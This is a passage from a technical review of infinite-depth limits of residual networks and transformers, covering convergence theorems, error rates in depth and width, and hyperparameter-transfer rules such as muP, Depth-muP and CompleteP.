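and the Mean ODE is dh/ds = 2ch, with output h_0 e^(2c). For c = 1/2, the output is h_0 e. A network with L blocks and infinitely many units in each gives h_0 (1 + 1/L)^L, exactly the Euler example from the start. Half of the drift 2c comes from the learned change in v and half from the learned change in u, which on average moves by half its own typical size. So the local updates are large here, even though the untrained network was just the identity.

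### Why depth times hidden width is what counts

One can solve the Mean ODE numerically by taking L Euler steps and replacing the expectation at each step with an average over M random draws of Z_k(s). The Euler steps cause a discretisation error of order 1/L. The random draws cause a sampling error of order 1/√(LM), the same as if one had averaged over all LM draws at once, because the errors at different steps are independent and partly cancel.

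The forward pass of a residual network has the same form, except that after the first training step its units are no longer independent draws from the limiting distribution. Chizat handles this by giving each of the LM units an imaginary partner that starts with the same weights but is trained with the exact h(s) and b(s) of the limit, so the partners stay exactly independent of each other. A real unit drifts from its partner only to the extent that the network's stream and gradients differ from those of the limit, and they differ only a little because they are averages over many units. One can bound the drift of the units and the error in the stream and gradients together, one training step at a time, and each step adds only a new discretisation and sampling error to the existing errors. Probabilists call this near-independence of many weakly interacting units propagation of chaos.

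The result, Chizat's Theorem 1, is that with high probability the stream, the backward signal and the weights of every unit stay within

C (1/L + 1/√(LM))

of the limit during the first k steps. The constant C depends on D, on the smoothness of the units and the loss, and on the total training time kη, but not on L or M. The theorem holds only when the bound itself is small enough. If all units start with the same nonrandom weights, the second term disappears and the result reduces to the classical ODE limit with smooth weights.

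The hidden width M appears only in the product LM, which therefore acts as an effective width. In the one-number example, the relative variance of the output due to sampling after one step is, to leading order, ((1 + c)⁴ + 4c²)/(LM). With c = 1/2, the typical relative sampling error is 2.5/√(LM), which is about 2.5% for both 100 blocks of 100 units and 10,000 blocks of one unit. The discretisation error, about 1/(2L), is 0.5% for the first network and 0.005% for the second.

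A network with a single unit per block thus converges to the same limit as one with very wide blocks. Chizat compares this to stochastic gradient descent, with 1/L as the learning rate and M as the batch size. If the total number of examples is fixed, larger batches let more of the work run in parallel but do not bring the training path closer to its continuous limit.

Ding and colleagues had obtained the same limit in 2022, with an error of order 1/L + 1/√M. Their proof needs M to go to infinity and the initial weights to be correlated across blocks, which is not how practitioners initialise networks. With 100 blocks of 100 units, and ignoring constants, their second term is 0.1 and Chizat's is 0.01. Their bound does not use the cancellation between blocks, so it does not guarantee a small error for a deep network with narrow blocks. The limit is much more relevant to real networks if depth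 alone is enough to reach it, because these networks usually have an M comparable to D, which seems far from the case of fixed D and infinite M.

### Testing the rates

Chizat trained small networks with tanh neurons and D = 10 on ten random input-output pairs for 100 gradient steps, by which time the loss was close to zero. As a stand-in for the limit, he used a network with 1,000 blocks of 1,000 neurons. The root-mean-square error of the output, averaged over ten repetitions, closely followed

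0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM)

The theorem gives the powers of L and M but not the two coefficients, which Chizat adjusted by hand. The table lists the formula's values for four shapes. The targets have a typical size of 1.

| Blocks L | Neurons per block M | Discretisation error | Sampling error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0015 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.0070 | 0.022 |
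| 100 | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0022 | 0.0037 |

By this formula, 100 blocks of one neuron each come about as close to the limit as 10 blocks of 100 neurons, with a tenth of the neurons in total. The discretisation error is the larger of the two errors only if M is more than about twice L. The agreement after 100 steps is reassuring because the proven error bounds grow quickly with training time. However, the test problem is very small, and the network only has to memorise ten examples.

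For lazy networks, Chizat multiplies the blocks' outputs by a further factor a and divides the learning rates by a². (This a is a scale, unlike the exponent in the earlier discussion of multipliers.) The limit is now the linearised version of the Mean ODE, in which each unit responds to its weight changes as if they were infinitesimal. Theorem 2 bounds the distance from this limit by

C (1/a + 1/L + a/√(LM))

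The first term is the error from treating the units as linear. In the last term, the factor a amplifies the initial randomness. Both terms vanish only if a goes to infinity more slowly than √(LM), the value at which the SDE describes the limit instead.

In the one-number example with a = 1, each weight's growth speeds up that of its partner in the same unit. Linearisation removes this feedback, which also disappears when a is large. If training takes many small steps and C is the sum of c over these steps, the stream drifts by a sinh(2C/a) times h. For C = 1, the factor multiplying h is 3.63 when a = 1 and 2.01 when a = 10, compared with 2 in the linearised model.

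A network also approaches the linearised limit more slowly. The sum of the first and last terms is smallest at a = (LM)^(1/4), where it equals 2/(LM)^(1/4). For LM = 100,000 this is 0.11, while 1/√(LM) is 0.003. These figures omit constants, but the slower rate alone makes the linearised limit a worse description of a finite network.

### What a large embedding dimension does to the error

The constants in Theorems 1 and 2 depend on D in an unspecified way, which is unsatisfactory for networks where D is in the thousands. The theorems also assume that a unit's output changes at a bounded rate in all its weights together, which is false for an ordinary neuron vρ(u·h), since its sensitivity to u grows with v. Chizat's Theorem 3 treats two-layer perceptron blocks specifically, at residual scales of at most √D/(LM), and replaces the bound by

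C (1/L + √(D/(LM)))

where C depends on the number of steps but not on D. The error is the root-mean-square difference per coordinate. The factor √D comes from the output weights, whose entries have a standard deviation of √D at the largest allowed scale. An average over LM such entries is off by about √D/√(LM).

If M is proportional to D, as in most real networks, the second term is of order 1/√L whatever the width. With L = 100 and D = M, it is 0.1 before constants, ten times the discretisation term. The largest deviation of such a network's stream from the Mean ODE is therefore random and differs from one initialisation to the next, so it can't be calculated once, as a smooth correction of order 1/L could be.

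The theorem requires D and log L to be at most proportional to M. It also requires clipping the factor v_j·b/D to fixed limits in the update of u_j, because otherwise a few extreme values could grow out of control from step to step. The bound in this form also assumes that the same factor is clipped in the backward pass, which is less common in practice. Without that second clipping, D has to be at most proportional to √M. Chizat believes that both conditions on D could be relaxed by replacing M with LM, but has not proved it.

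Chizat checked the bound on 2,100 networks with up to 200 blocks, up to 200 neurons per block and D up to 100. He fitted a coefficient for each of the two terms, separately for each number of training steps. The formula matched the measured errors well unless D/(LM) was large, in which case the errors could be far bigger than the formula gives, probably because they compound from block to block. Chizat suspects that the average error can't be bounded without stronger clipping, because very rare networks explode, as in Zhang and Hayou's linear example.

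### Taking the embedding dimension to infinity

The Mean ODE still describes a stream with D coordinates. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, take D to infinity as well. In this limit the coordinates of the stream become independent copies of a single random process, and averages over the D coordinates become expectations. Replacing an average over D coordinates with an expectation costs an error of order 1/√D, so the total error after a fixed number of steps is at most

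C (1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D)

with high probability. The theorem covers all shapes that satisfy Theorem 3's conditions on D, M and L, with no need for the widths to be proportional. When M is proportional to D, the bound is of order 1/√L + 1/√D, so the limits in depth and embedding dimension commute during training. Chaintron and colleagues describe this as the first convergence proof for networks with two-layer blocks that learn features as L, M and D all go to infinity.

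The limiting process is simpler than the generally non-Gaussian one for 1/√L branches. The noise from the initial block weights averages out, so a coordinate's only remaining randomness comes from its entries in the matrices that map the input into the stream and the stream to the output. Each coordinate is a fixed linear combination of these few entries, even if the neurons are nonlinear. If the two matrices are Gaussian, the stream is also Gaussian throughout training, and its covariances describe it completely.

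Much of the proof's difficulty comes from a weak correlation. The drift of one coordinate is the average of ρ(u·h/D) times the corresponding entry of v. That entry has size √D, and its correlation with the neuron's input is only of order 1/√D, because it is one of D entries that influenced the past updates of u. The product is of order 1, so ignoring the correlation would remove part of the drift even when D is large. To track the correlation, Chaintron and colleagues use the fact that a neuron's 2D initial weights affect its path only through their inner products with past values of the stream and the backward signal. For one training example and k steps, there are only 2k of these inner products. They then use the cavity method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, to compare the network with one that is missing a single coordinate.

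The conditions are stricter than for the Mean ODE alone. The activation function needs bounded derivatives up to fifth order, which rules out ReLU but allows smooth approximations to it. The network has no layer normalisation, and the theorem requires gradient clipping, as Theorem 3 does. The number of steps is fixed while the network grows, and the constant C grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps times the number of training examples. The bound therefore establishes the rate at which the error falls, but it is far too large to give a useful estimate of the error in any realistic training run. Chaintron and colleagues expect that a more careful proof would greatly reduce the dependence on the number of examples, which is only logarithmic in Chizat's theorems.

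Their measured constants are moderate. They trained tanh networks with 50 blocks for 15 steps on ten random examples and compared the final stream with that of a reference network with M = D = 2,000. The error followed the square root of the sum of the squares of two terms, 0.8√(D/(LM)) and 2.5/√D. The discretisation error was not visible in the plots, which they attribute to a small coefficient. But the reference network also had 50 blocks, so most of this error would have cancelled. For linear networks they could compute the limit itself. After five steps, the corresponding coefficients were 0.67 and 0.44, and the discretisation error was again negligible. Chizat's experiments at D = 10 are therefore better evidence for the 1/L term.

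### The error of the output

The network's output was closer to its limit than the theorem requires. Chaintron and colleagues conjecture that its error is of order

1/L + D/(LM) + 1/√D

so that the middle term loses its square root. In their experiments, 0.15 D/(LM) and 0.9/√D, combined in the same way as before, fitted the output error very well. Their explanation is that the output is an average over the D coordinates of the stream. The random deviations of the coordinates mostly cancel in this average, which leaves an error of order 1/√(LM), smaller than 1/√D for the shapes in question. But deviations that arise at different points of the forward and backward passes also multiply each other, and these products do not average to zero.

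A standard random matrix shows both effects. Take N independent standard Gaussian vectors x_j with D coordinates, and let

S = (1/N) Σ_j x_j x_jᵀ

S is the matrix from the derivation of the phase diagram, with N = LM and x_j = v_j/σ, and its average is the identity. Applying S − I to a vector b gives a vector about √(D/N) times as long as b, but its direction is random, so a readout that is independent of S changes by only about 1/√N. Applying S − I twice gives, on average, (D + 1)/N times b, which points along b and does not cancel. For D = 1,000 and N = 100,000, the stream has an error of 10%, while the readout has a random error of 0.3% and a systematic error of 1%.

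If the conjecture is right, the √(D/(LM)) term is no longer an obstacle to prediction. With M proportional to D, D/(LM) is of order 1/L, like the discretisation error. According to the heuristic argument, the D/(LM) term is also a systematic shift, so in principle one could calculate it and add it to the limit. Nobody has proved the conjecture or computed the shift for a trained nonlinear network.

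### The shape that comes closest to the limit

A network with two-layer blocks, depth L, hidden width M and embedding dimension D has about P = 2LMD parameters. For fixed P, increasing D reduces the 1/√D error but increases the sampling error, both directly and by reducing LM. Since LM is proportional to P/D, the two terms for the stream are of order D/√P and 1/√D. They balance when D grows like P^(1/3), which gives an error of order P^(−1/6). For the output, the conjectured terms are of order D²/P and 1/√D, which balance when D grows like P^(2/5) and give an error of order P^(−1/5).

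These calculations fix only the product of L and M. The depth must be large enough to keep 1/L below the other errors, but Chaintron and colleagues recommend making it no larger. A computer must process blocks one after another, but it can process the units within a block in parallel. The table gives the resulting shapes.

| Error to minimise | Embedding dimension D | Hidden width M | Depth L | Best error |
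|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream | P^(1/3) | P^(1/2) | P^(1/6) | P^(−1/6) |
| Output (conjectured) | P^(2/5) | P^(2/5) | P^(1/5) | P^(−1/5) |

For the output error, both widths should grow as the square of the depth. A thousandfold increase in parameters would then make the network about 4 times deeper and 16 times wider. Chaintron and colleagues point out that practitioners already scale the two widths in proportion and faster than the depth. Convergence is slow, since halving the output error takes 32 times as many parameters and halving the stream error takes 64 times as many.

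With all constants set to one, a network with 10 billion parameters would have about 100 blocks, widths of 10,000 and an output error of about 1%. All three terms of the conjectured bound are equal at this shape, so correcting only for finite depth would leave errors just as large from the finite widths. The rule also concerns only the distance between a network and its limit. A different shape may have the lowest loss for a given amount of computation, because being close to the limit helps only to the extent that the limit itself performs well.

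## Carrying hyperparameters from shallow to deep networks

The infinite-depth limit has a practical use even if no one calculates it. If networks with 8 and 128 blocks are both close to the same limit, they are close to each other, so their training curves should nearly agree and the same learning rate should suit both. Bordelon and colleagues built their work on depth around this argument. They look for a scaling rule that has a well-defined limit, makes features change at a rate independent of size, and keeps the finite-size error as small as possible.

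### How depth shifts the best learning rate

Suppose that after a fixed number of steps, the loss at learning rate η is

loss_L(η) = loss_∞(η) + c(η)/L + smaller terms

Let κ be the second derivative of loss_∞ at its minimum, and c′ the slope of c at the same point. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best learning rate at depth L differs from the best one in the limit by about −c′/(κL). Because the loss is almost flat near its minimum, using the depth-L rate in a very deep network raises that network's loss by only about c′²/(2κL²). The shallow network's own loss differs from the limit by c/L, which shrinks more slowly with depth. A shallow network's best learning rate can therefore be nearly optimal for a very deep network even when its loss is still far from the limit.

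We can check this for the linear network with 1/√L branches, whose output after one step was ηyq(1 + 1/L)^(L−1). The output equals the target y if η = 1/(q(1 + 1/L)^(L−1)). With 8 blocks, this learning rate is 19% above the limiting value 1/(qe), and with 64 blocks it is 2.4% above. If an infinitely deep network is trained for one step at the 8-block rate, its output overshoots the target and 3.7% of the initial loss remains. At the 64-block rate, less than 0.06% remains. Without a branch multiplier, the output would be ηyqL2^(L−1), and going from 8 to 16 blocks would require dividing the learning rate by 512.

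The argument has a gap, because a limit can exist at every fixed setting while the best setting keeps changing with depth. Suppose the branch multiplier is a/L, where a is a constant to tune, but deep networks do better with 1/√L. The best a then grows like √L, so a value tuned on a shallow network is too small for a deep one. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that, among the rules with a feature-learning limit, only the best one allows transfer. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) prove a version of this claim in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*.

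### The scaling rules

The table gives the rules for a pre-normalised transformer trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step. The rules start from a small base model with well-tuned hyperparameters. Each entry is the factor that multiplies a base hyperparameter when the new model has r_D times the embedding dimension and r_L times the depth.

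| Setting | μP | Depth-μP | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch multiplier | 1 | 1/√r_L | 1/r_L |
| Initial variance, block matrices | 1/r_D | 1/r_D | 1/r_D |
| Learning rate, block matrices | 1/r_D | 1/(r_D √r_L) | 1/r_D |
| Learning rate, biases and normalisation weights in blocks | 1 | 1/√r_L | 1 |
| Adam's ε, block matrices | 1/r_D | 1/(r_D √r_L) | 1/(r_D r_L) |
| Weight decay, block matrices | r_D | r_D | r_D |
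| Output multiplier | 1/r_D | 1/r_D | 1/r_D |

The initial variance and learning rate of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, are the same in all three columns. The rules give the same values for the base model. If that model has 2 layers, CompleteP's branch multiplier is 1 at 2 layers and 1/64 at 128 layers.

Dey and colleagues added several of these entries to the earlier rules. To prevent division by zero, Adam adds a small constant ε to the typical gradient size it divides by. Gradients inside the blocks shrink in proportion to the branch multiplier and to 1/D. If ε stayed fixed, it would eventually exceed the gradients, and the blocks of a large network would barely learn. In practice a very small ε also works, and Dey and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁶. Their original table had the wrong ε for the embedding matrix. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth,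 Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) corrected it to a factor of 1/r_D.

AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so the factor r_D cancels the lower learning rate of a wider network. Depth needs no such correction, because the decay and the gradient step both contain the learning rate and stay in proportion. Earlier descriptions of the 1/√L rule left out the row for biases and normalisation weights, and Dey and colleagues found that deep transformers then became unstable within ten training steps. Adding the row fixed the instability.

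### Early tests with 1/√depth branches

Bordelon and colleagues trained convolutional networks without normalisation on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs. Under μP alone, the best learning rate carried over from narrow to wide networks but not from shallow to deep ones. When they also multiplied each residual branch by 1/√L, the best learning rate, momentum and weight decay all transferred across both width and depth. In a more standard design, with two convolutions per block and batch normalisation, learning rates transferred to some extent without the multiplier and more reliably with it.

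They also trained vision transformers with Adam, for 20 epochs on the small version of ImageNet and 10 epochs on the full one. The best learning rate transferred across depth with or without layer normalisation. With normalisation, it transferred even without the 1/√L multiplier.

Yang and colleagues tested blocks with a single weight matrix, the case their theory covers. They trained networks of width 256 with 8 to 1,024 blocks on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, using Adam. Under Depth-μP, the best learning rate shifted a little among the shallowest networks and settled near 0.001 from 64 blocks onwards. When they scaled the multiplier but not the learning rate, the best rate drifted strongly. It also drifted, apparently upwards, with a 1/L multiplier and a constant learning rate, and the loss was worse than under Depth-μP. The 1/L rule also has a limit in which the network learns features, so having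 such a limit was not enough for the learning rate to transfer at these depths.

Hyperparameter transfer also doesn't guarantee that extra depth is useful. When Yang and colleagues applied ReLU before the matrix in each block instead of after it, Depth-μP still kept the best learning rate stable, but networks with more than 8 blocks were no better than those with 8. They attribute this to neighbouring blocks receiving almost the same inputs and gradients, and therefore learning almost the same thing.

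Hyperparameters were harder to carry over for blocks with two weight matrices, because the best settings changed with depth. These blocks also did worse than one-matrix blocks at an equal number of layers, although longer training sometimes closed the gap. Yang and colleagues traced the problem by varying the learning rate η and the multiplier constant a together. When they doubled η in a network with 2 blocks, they had to divide a by four to keep the loss about the same. With 1,024 blocks, they had to halve a. The laziness of two-layer blocks explains both results. Adam changes each matrix by an amount proportional to η, so in a shallow network the product of the two matrices' changes contributes a term proportional to aη² to the stream. In a deep network with 1/√L branches, this product is negligible, and the separate changes contribute terms proportional to aη.

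A scaling rule can rescale the best combination of η and a by a power of depth, but it cannot turn one of these trade-offs into the other. According to Yang and colleagues, the only stable way to avoid the problem is to use a multiplier of order 1/L, which gives up the feature diversity they wanted to preserve. They concluded that no such rule would transfer settings robustly across the depth of a transformer.

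Yang and colleagues trained transformers on about 4 billion tokens of web text with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large language models. At the end of training, the best learning rate fell with depth L roughly as 1/√L, as Depth-μP prescribes. In the middle of training, it was about the same at every depth. The deeper models also started out worse than the shallow ones and overtook them only later. Yang and colleagues thought the 1/√L rule might be useful for transformers but fragile, because even a change in training time could make it fail.

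The constant a had little effect on these transformers. In a transformer with pre-normalised blocks and a final normalisation, multiplying every branch by a has the same effect as dividing the embedding vector by a. Changing the multiplier from 1/√L to 1/L is equivalent to making the embedding vector and its Adam learning rate √L times larger. Depth-μP and CompleteP therefore differ here mainly in the weight of the input in the residual stream and in the learning rate inside the blocks.

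### CompleteP and its three criteria

Dey and colleagues choose a rule by three criteria. First, the stream must stay of order 1 at initialisation, however large the network, which requires a multiplier of order 1/√L or less. Second, each block's weight changes must move the stream by order 1/L, and changes to the embedding and output matrices must have effects of order 1. A multiplier of L^(−α) meets both criteria for any α from 1/2 to 1 if the learning rate is scaled to match. The third criterion, complete feature learning, requires that no layer become lazy with respect to any subset of the weights. When blocks have two or more layers, only the 1/L multiplier satisfies it.

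They offer a heuristic reason why laziness should also prevent transfer. The best hyperparameters for a shallow network depend on both the linear and the nonlinear effects of changing a block's weights. With a multiplier larger than 1/L, the nonlinear effects within each block shrink as depth grows, so the deep network is solving a somewhat different problem from the one used for tuning.

In the first test, Dey and colleagues trained language models with D = 256 and 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens of text, using AdamW. They varied the learning rate and, separately, the size of the initial weights. The best values changed with depth under standard scaling, μP and the 1/√L rule, but not under CompleteP. When every model used the settings of the 2-layer model, only CompleteP models consistently improved with depth.

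The second test was closer to ordinary practice, with 20 training tokens per parameter, batch sizes that depended on the compute budget, and well-tuned weight decay. All the models were now much less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses when Dey and colleagues reused the 2-layer settings. They then trained models of several shapes with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding and output matrices. The compute savings in the table are relative to μP at the same shape.

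| Rule | Loss, 32 layers, D = 1,984 | Compute saved | Loss, 179 layers, D = 832 | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μP | 2.302 | – | 2.386 | – |
| 1/√L branches | 2.326 | −19.6% | 2.417 | −23.7% |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 11.8% | 2.330 | 34.4% |

Average accuracy on downstream tasks such as reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning rose from 54.3% under μP to 55.2% under CompleteP for the 32-layer model, and from 52.0% to 54.3% for the 179-layer model. CompleteP also performed better in smaller models trained on 200 tokens per parameter.

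The savings come partly from the design of the comparison. Dey and colleagues tuned the settings at 2 layers and did not retune them for each rule at 32 or 179 layers. They attribute the growing gap between CompleteP and μP to the increasingly poor settings of the deep μP models. The savings therefore measure the benefit of using CompleteP without retuning, not how much better its limit is. The percentages also rely on a curve of loss against compute with only three points, though these span a 256-fold range of compute.

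CompleteP makes deep, narrow models more competitive, but they are still not optimal. With 1.5 billion parameters, the loss stays within 1% of the best value down to about 12 embedding dimensions per layer, compared with about 39 for μP. The best width-to-depth ratio is the same under both rules and increases with model size.

### Conflicting results for transformers

Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple soon obtained a different result for the 1/√L rule. They trained transformers on RedPajama, a public text dataset, with AdamW and the corrected ε. The best learning rate transferred across depth with either multiplier, and the largest model did slightly better with 1/√L. Their models had an additional normalisation inside the attention blocks, but removing it did not break transfer. They point out that Dey and colleagues' published code used the same ε for all weights, contrary to Dey and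 colleagues' own table. Nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement. The two groups also used different data and training schedules, and the Megatron experiments suggest that such differences can matter.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested transfer over a much larger range. They tuned a model with 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens and reused the settings, without further tuning, in a run with about 600 times the compute. Width, batch size and training length also grew and needed their own scaling rules, so the run did not test depth alone. The tuning gave each type of weight its own learning rate and other settings, plus an adjustment that varied along the depth of the network. They extended this adjustment to deeper networks by interpolating it as a function of layer time l/L, as one would if the settings themselves had a continuous limit.

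With a single tuned value of each setting for the whole network, the small model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss as it did with separate values. In the large run, this factor fell to 1.32. Mlodozeniec and colleagues do not know whether it fell because the settings transferred imperfectly or because separate values help less in large networks.

Other researchers have extended the rules to optimisers that treat a weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, use a matrix norm for this purpose. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can increase the root-mean-square size of a vector. For a block β W₂W₁h whose matrices change by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ in one step, they require that

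β‖W₂‖‖W₁‖, β‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖, β‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖ and β‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖

are all of order 1/L. The last three conditions make every kind of update as large as stability permits. The first follows from them, since it is the product of the second and third expressions divided by the fourth. If the initial matrices have norms of order 1, β must therefore be of order 1/L.

A block with one matrix needs only β‖ΔW‖ of order 1/L and β‖W‖ of order 1/√L or less, so both multipliers are allowed. Blocks with more than two matrices follow the same rule as blocks with two. Zheng and colleagues derive these conditions from one gradient step in a linear network. They need further assumptions to extend them to nonlinear networks and longer training.

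Turning these conditions into a learning rate requires knowing the norm of the optimiser's updates. Muon, for example, replaces the averaged gradient of a matrix with a matrix that has the same singular directions but equal singular values, so that no direction dominates the step. In the Muon-Kimi variant, the update of a D × D matrix has norm 0.2η√D, where η is the learning rate. With a 1/L multiplier this norm has to be of order 1, so the learning rate should fall like 1/√D and not depend on depth. With a 1/√L multiplier, the learning rate would also have to fall like 1/√L. In experiments with language models similar to GPT-2, Zheng and colleagues found that settings transferred reliably across width and depth under the 1/L rule. Under the 1/√L rule, training was often unstable or the best settings shifted, which agrees with Dey and colleagues.

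In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) study Scion, an optimiser that uses a chosen matrix norm to limit the size of each update and, in one version, of the weights. They show that the first two of Dey and colleagues' criteria hold under 1/√L scaling if the blocks' learning rate is proportional to 1/√L, and under 1/L scaling if it is constant. These two criteria are enough for their derivation of transfer across depth. Complete feature learning again requires 1/L. They tested transfer and feature learning on small GPT models, vision transformers, and image networks made only of perceptrons.

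If Pot and colleagues are right, Dey and colleagues' third criterion concerns how well a deep network uses its blocks and is not needed for a stable learning rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' result for the 1/√L rule also fits this view. But this view does not explain why Zheng and colleagues saw the same rule fail, so something besides the choice of multiplier must also affect whether hyperparameters transfer.

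### What a stable learning rate says about the limit

Transfer is useful only because the best settings converge faster than the loss, since there would be no reason to train a large network if a small one already had the same loss. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if the extra loss from using a small network's best setting in an infinitely large one shrinks faster than the gap between the two networks' losses. Suppose the loss gap shrinks with size n like n^(−p) and the error in the best setting like n^(−r). Near a minimum, the extra loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks like n^(−2r), and transfer is fast when r is greater than p/2. They prove that under the same condition, tuning a small network and training a large one works better than using the whole compute budget to tune at a single size.

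If the loss has a smooth expansion in 1/L, as assumed above, p and r are both 1 and transfer is fast. General conditions guarantee only that r is at least p/2, and Ghosh and colleagues give an example that seems to reach this bound. They trained two-layer networks under μP to recognise whether a random vector with 64 coordinates is longer than the median, and the best learning rate approached its limit so slowly that transfer had no advantage. On another artificial task, the best learning rate changed abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the rates that were best for narrower networks were clearly wrong for wider ones. The best setting may therefore be stable over a range of sizes and still change at larger ones.

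The best learning rate transferred much better across widths in their language model, a four-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text with Adam. The best rate at width 128 was practically the best at width 2,048 as well, even though the part of the loss that more width could remove shrank only like n^(−0.52). To explain the difference, Ghosh and colleagues split the loss reduction at each step into contributions from different directions in each weight matrix. About 60 directions accounted for most of the reduction, and their contribution was nearly the same at all widths. The gains from extra width came from the many weaker directions, which had little influence on the best learning rate.

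With Muon, the loss reduction was spread over more directions, and at large widths the learning rate from width 128 was noticeably worse than the best one. But concentration in a few directions does not by itself determine whether transfer is fast. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) derives a criterion for fast transfer in width that closely resembles the expansion in 1/L. In that expansion, transfer is fast if the extra loss from using the transferred learning rate, c′²/(2κL²), divided by the loss gap, c/L, goes to zero. This ratio is c′²/(2κcL). In the paper's version, the quantities corresponding to c, c′ and κ all depend on the number of training steps, so the ratio need not vanish if training gets longer as the network grows.

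Ghosh and colleagues measured these rates only for width. In the nearest equivalent for depth, Yang and colleagues observed that the best learning rate settled at about 64 blocks, but this observation is too coarse to give an exponent.

Hyperparameters can also transfer where there is no ordinary limit. Adding blocks to a pre-normalised network without a multiplier extends the path of the residual stream instead of dividing it more finely. Even so, Bordelon and colleagues' vision transformers of this kind reused learning rates well across depths. Adam's total change to the stream, relative to the stream's size, should grow like √L η in such a network, so the best learning rate should fall like 1/√L. If depth increases fourfold, the best learning rate should only halve, which is a single step in a search that doubles the learning rate each time. This drift is easy to miss, especially if the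 loss depends only weakly on the learning rate, as in Dey and colleagues' longer training runs.

Weight decay, as well as the scaling rule, may be responsible for the stability. Pot and colleagues' review of earlier work describes a 2025 study by Kosson and colleagues, which found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of large training runs with Adam. For most of training, weight decay kept feature updates similar across widths.

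The network's outputs test convergence more directly. If the prediction for a fixed input has the form Q_∞ + c/L, the difference between the predictions at depths L and 2L should halve each time L doubles. After 250 training steps, the difference between Bordelon and colleagues' wide convolutional networks and their reference shrank roughly as 1/L. Dey and colleagues' language models seem to have been further from a limit. Under CompleteP, their loss kept improving up to 128 layers, so the function they computed was still changing with depth even though the best learning rate was not.

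## From the theorems to a transformer: attention, layer sizes and long training

The convergence theorems for networks that learn features concern perceptron blocks, which process one vector at a time. Half of a transformer's blocks are attention blocks, which mix the vectors of different tokens. The infinite-depth limit extends to attention, but researchers have proved less about that case. Production models violate several other assumptions of the theorems.

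### Attention heads as units

An attention block consists of M heads. Each head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, with d_k rows and D columns, where d_k is the head size. The head computes a query W_Q h_t from the stream h_t of token t, and a key W_K h_i and a value W_V h_i from each token i that it can see. Its output for token t is

φ_att(h; z)_t = W_Oᵀ Σ_i p_ti W_V h_i, with p_ti proportional to exp((W_Q h_t · W_K h_i)/√d_k)

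Here z stands for the four matrices, and the weights p_ti add up to 1. Softmax is the function that turns the scores in the exponent into weights.

Chizat treats a head as a unit in the same sense as a neuron, so an attention block is an average over M heads with random weights. As before, the average over a short stretch of layer time tends to an expectation. Since the two kinds of block alternate, each supplies half of the blocks in the stretch. The limit is the Transformer Mean ODE:

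dh/ds = ½ E[φ_mlp(h; Z_mlp(s))] + ½ E[φ_att(h; Z_att(s))]

Z_mlp(s) and Z_att(s) are distributed like the weights of a neuron and an attention head, respectively, at layer time s. The vector h now holds the streams of all tokens. The perceptron term updates each token's stream separately, while the attention term couples them. With standard initial weights, both expectations are zero, so the limiting transformer starts as the identity map.

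The order of the two blocks does not affect this limit. If an attention block with output f comes first and a perceptron block with output g second, the pair moves the stream by

(f + g)/L + g′f/L²

up to smaller terms, where g′f/L is the change that the first block causes in the second block's output. If the perceptron comes first, the last term is f′g/L², and if both blocks read the same stream in parallel, there is no such term. Over L/2 pairs, these differences add up to order 1/L. Anyone who wants to calculate the 1/L correction for a transformer therefore has to know how its blocks are arranged.

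Chizat's general theorem does not directly cover this equation, because the gradient of softmax attention grows with the cube of the weights. Chaintron and colleagues say only that their analysis applies "formally" to transformers with bounded head size. Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers*, proved convergence for transformers that consist of attention blocks alone, with a 1/L multiplier. Their proof relies on the optimiser to keep the weights within a fixed range throughout training. Adam's steps have a bounded size, so weight decay outweighs them once the weights are large. Without this bound on the weights, directly extending earlier proofs would give constants that grow triply exponentially with the number of steps.

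After a fixed number of steps, the error in Gibson and Reisinger's theorem is at most of order

1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) √M)

The bound holds for all inputs of bounded size at once, including inputs outside the training data, and its constant does not depend on the number of tokens. However, the sampling term is larger than in Chizat's theorem, as if one averaged over L^(2/3)M heads instead of LM. For 126 layers of 128 heads, it is 1.8% ignoring constants, compared with 0.8% at Chizat's rate. *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), an earlier analysis, has a sampling term of √(log(L + 1)/M), which is 19% for the same shape. This term is larger because the analysis does not use the cancellation between layers.

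Gibson and Reisinger leave out perceptron blocks, normalisation and the causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones. Their theorem therefore suits image models better than models that generate text. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) takes both the number of tokens and the number of heads to infinity and gives explicit convergence rates. It lists the joint theory of finite-size corrections as an open problem, so attention still lacks the next term that a controlled approximation needs.

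### Larger heads or more heads

The embedding dimension D usually equals the number of heads M times the head size d_k, so one can widen an attention block by enlarging its heads or adding more. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) show in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* that the two choices lead to different limits. They use methods from physics instead of formal proofs, but their transformers include perceptron blocks and layer normalisation.

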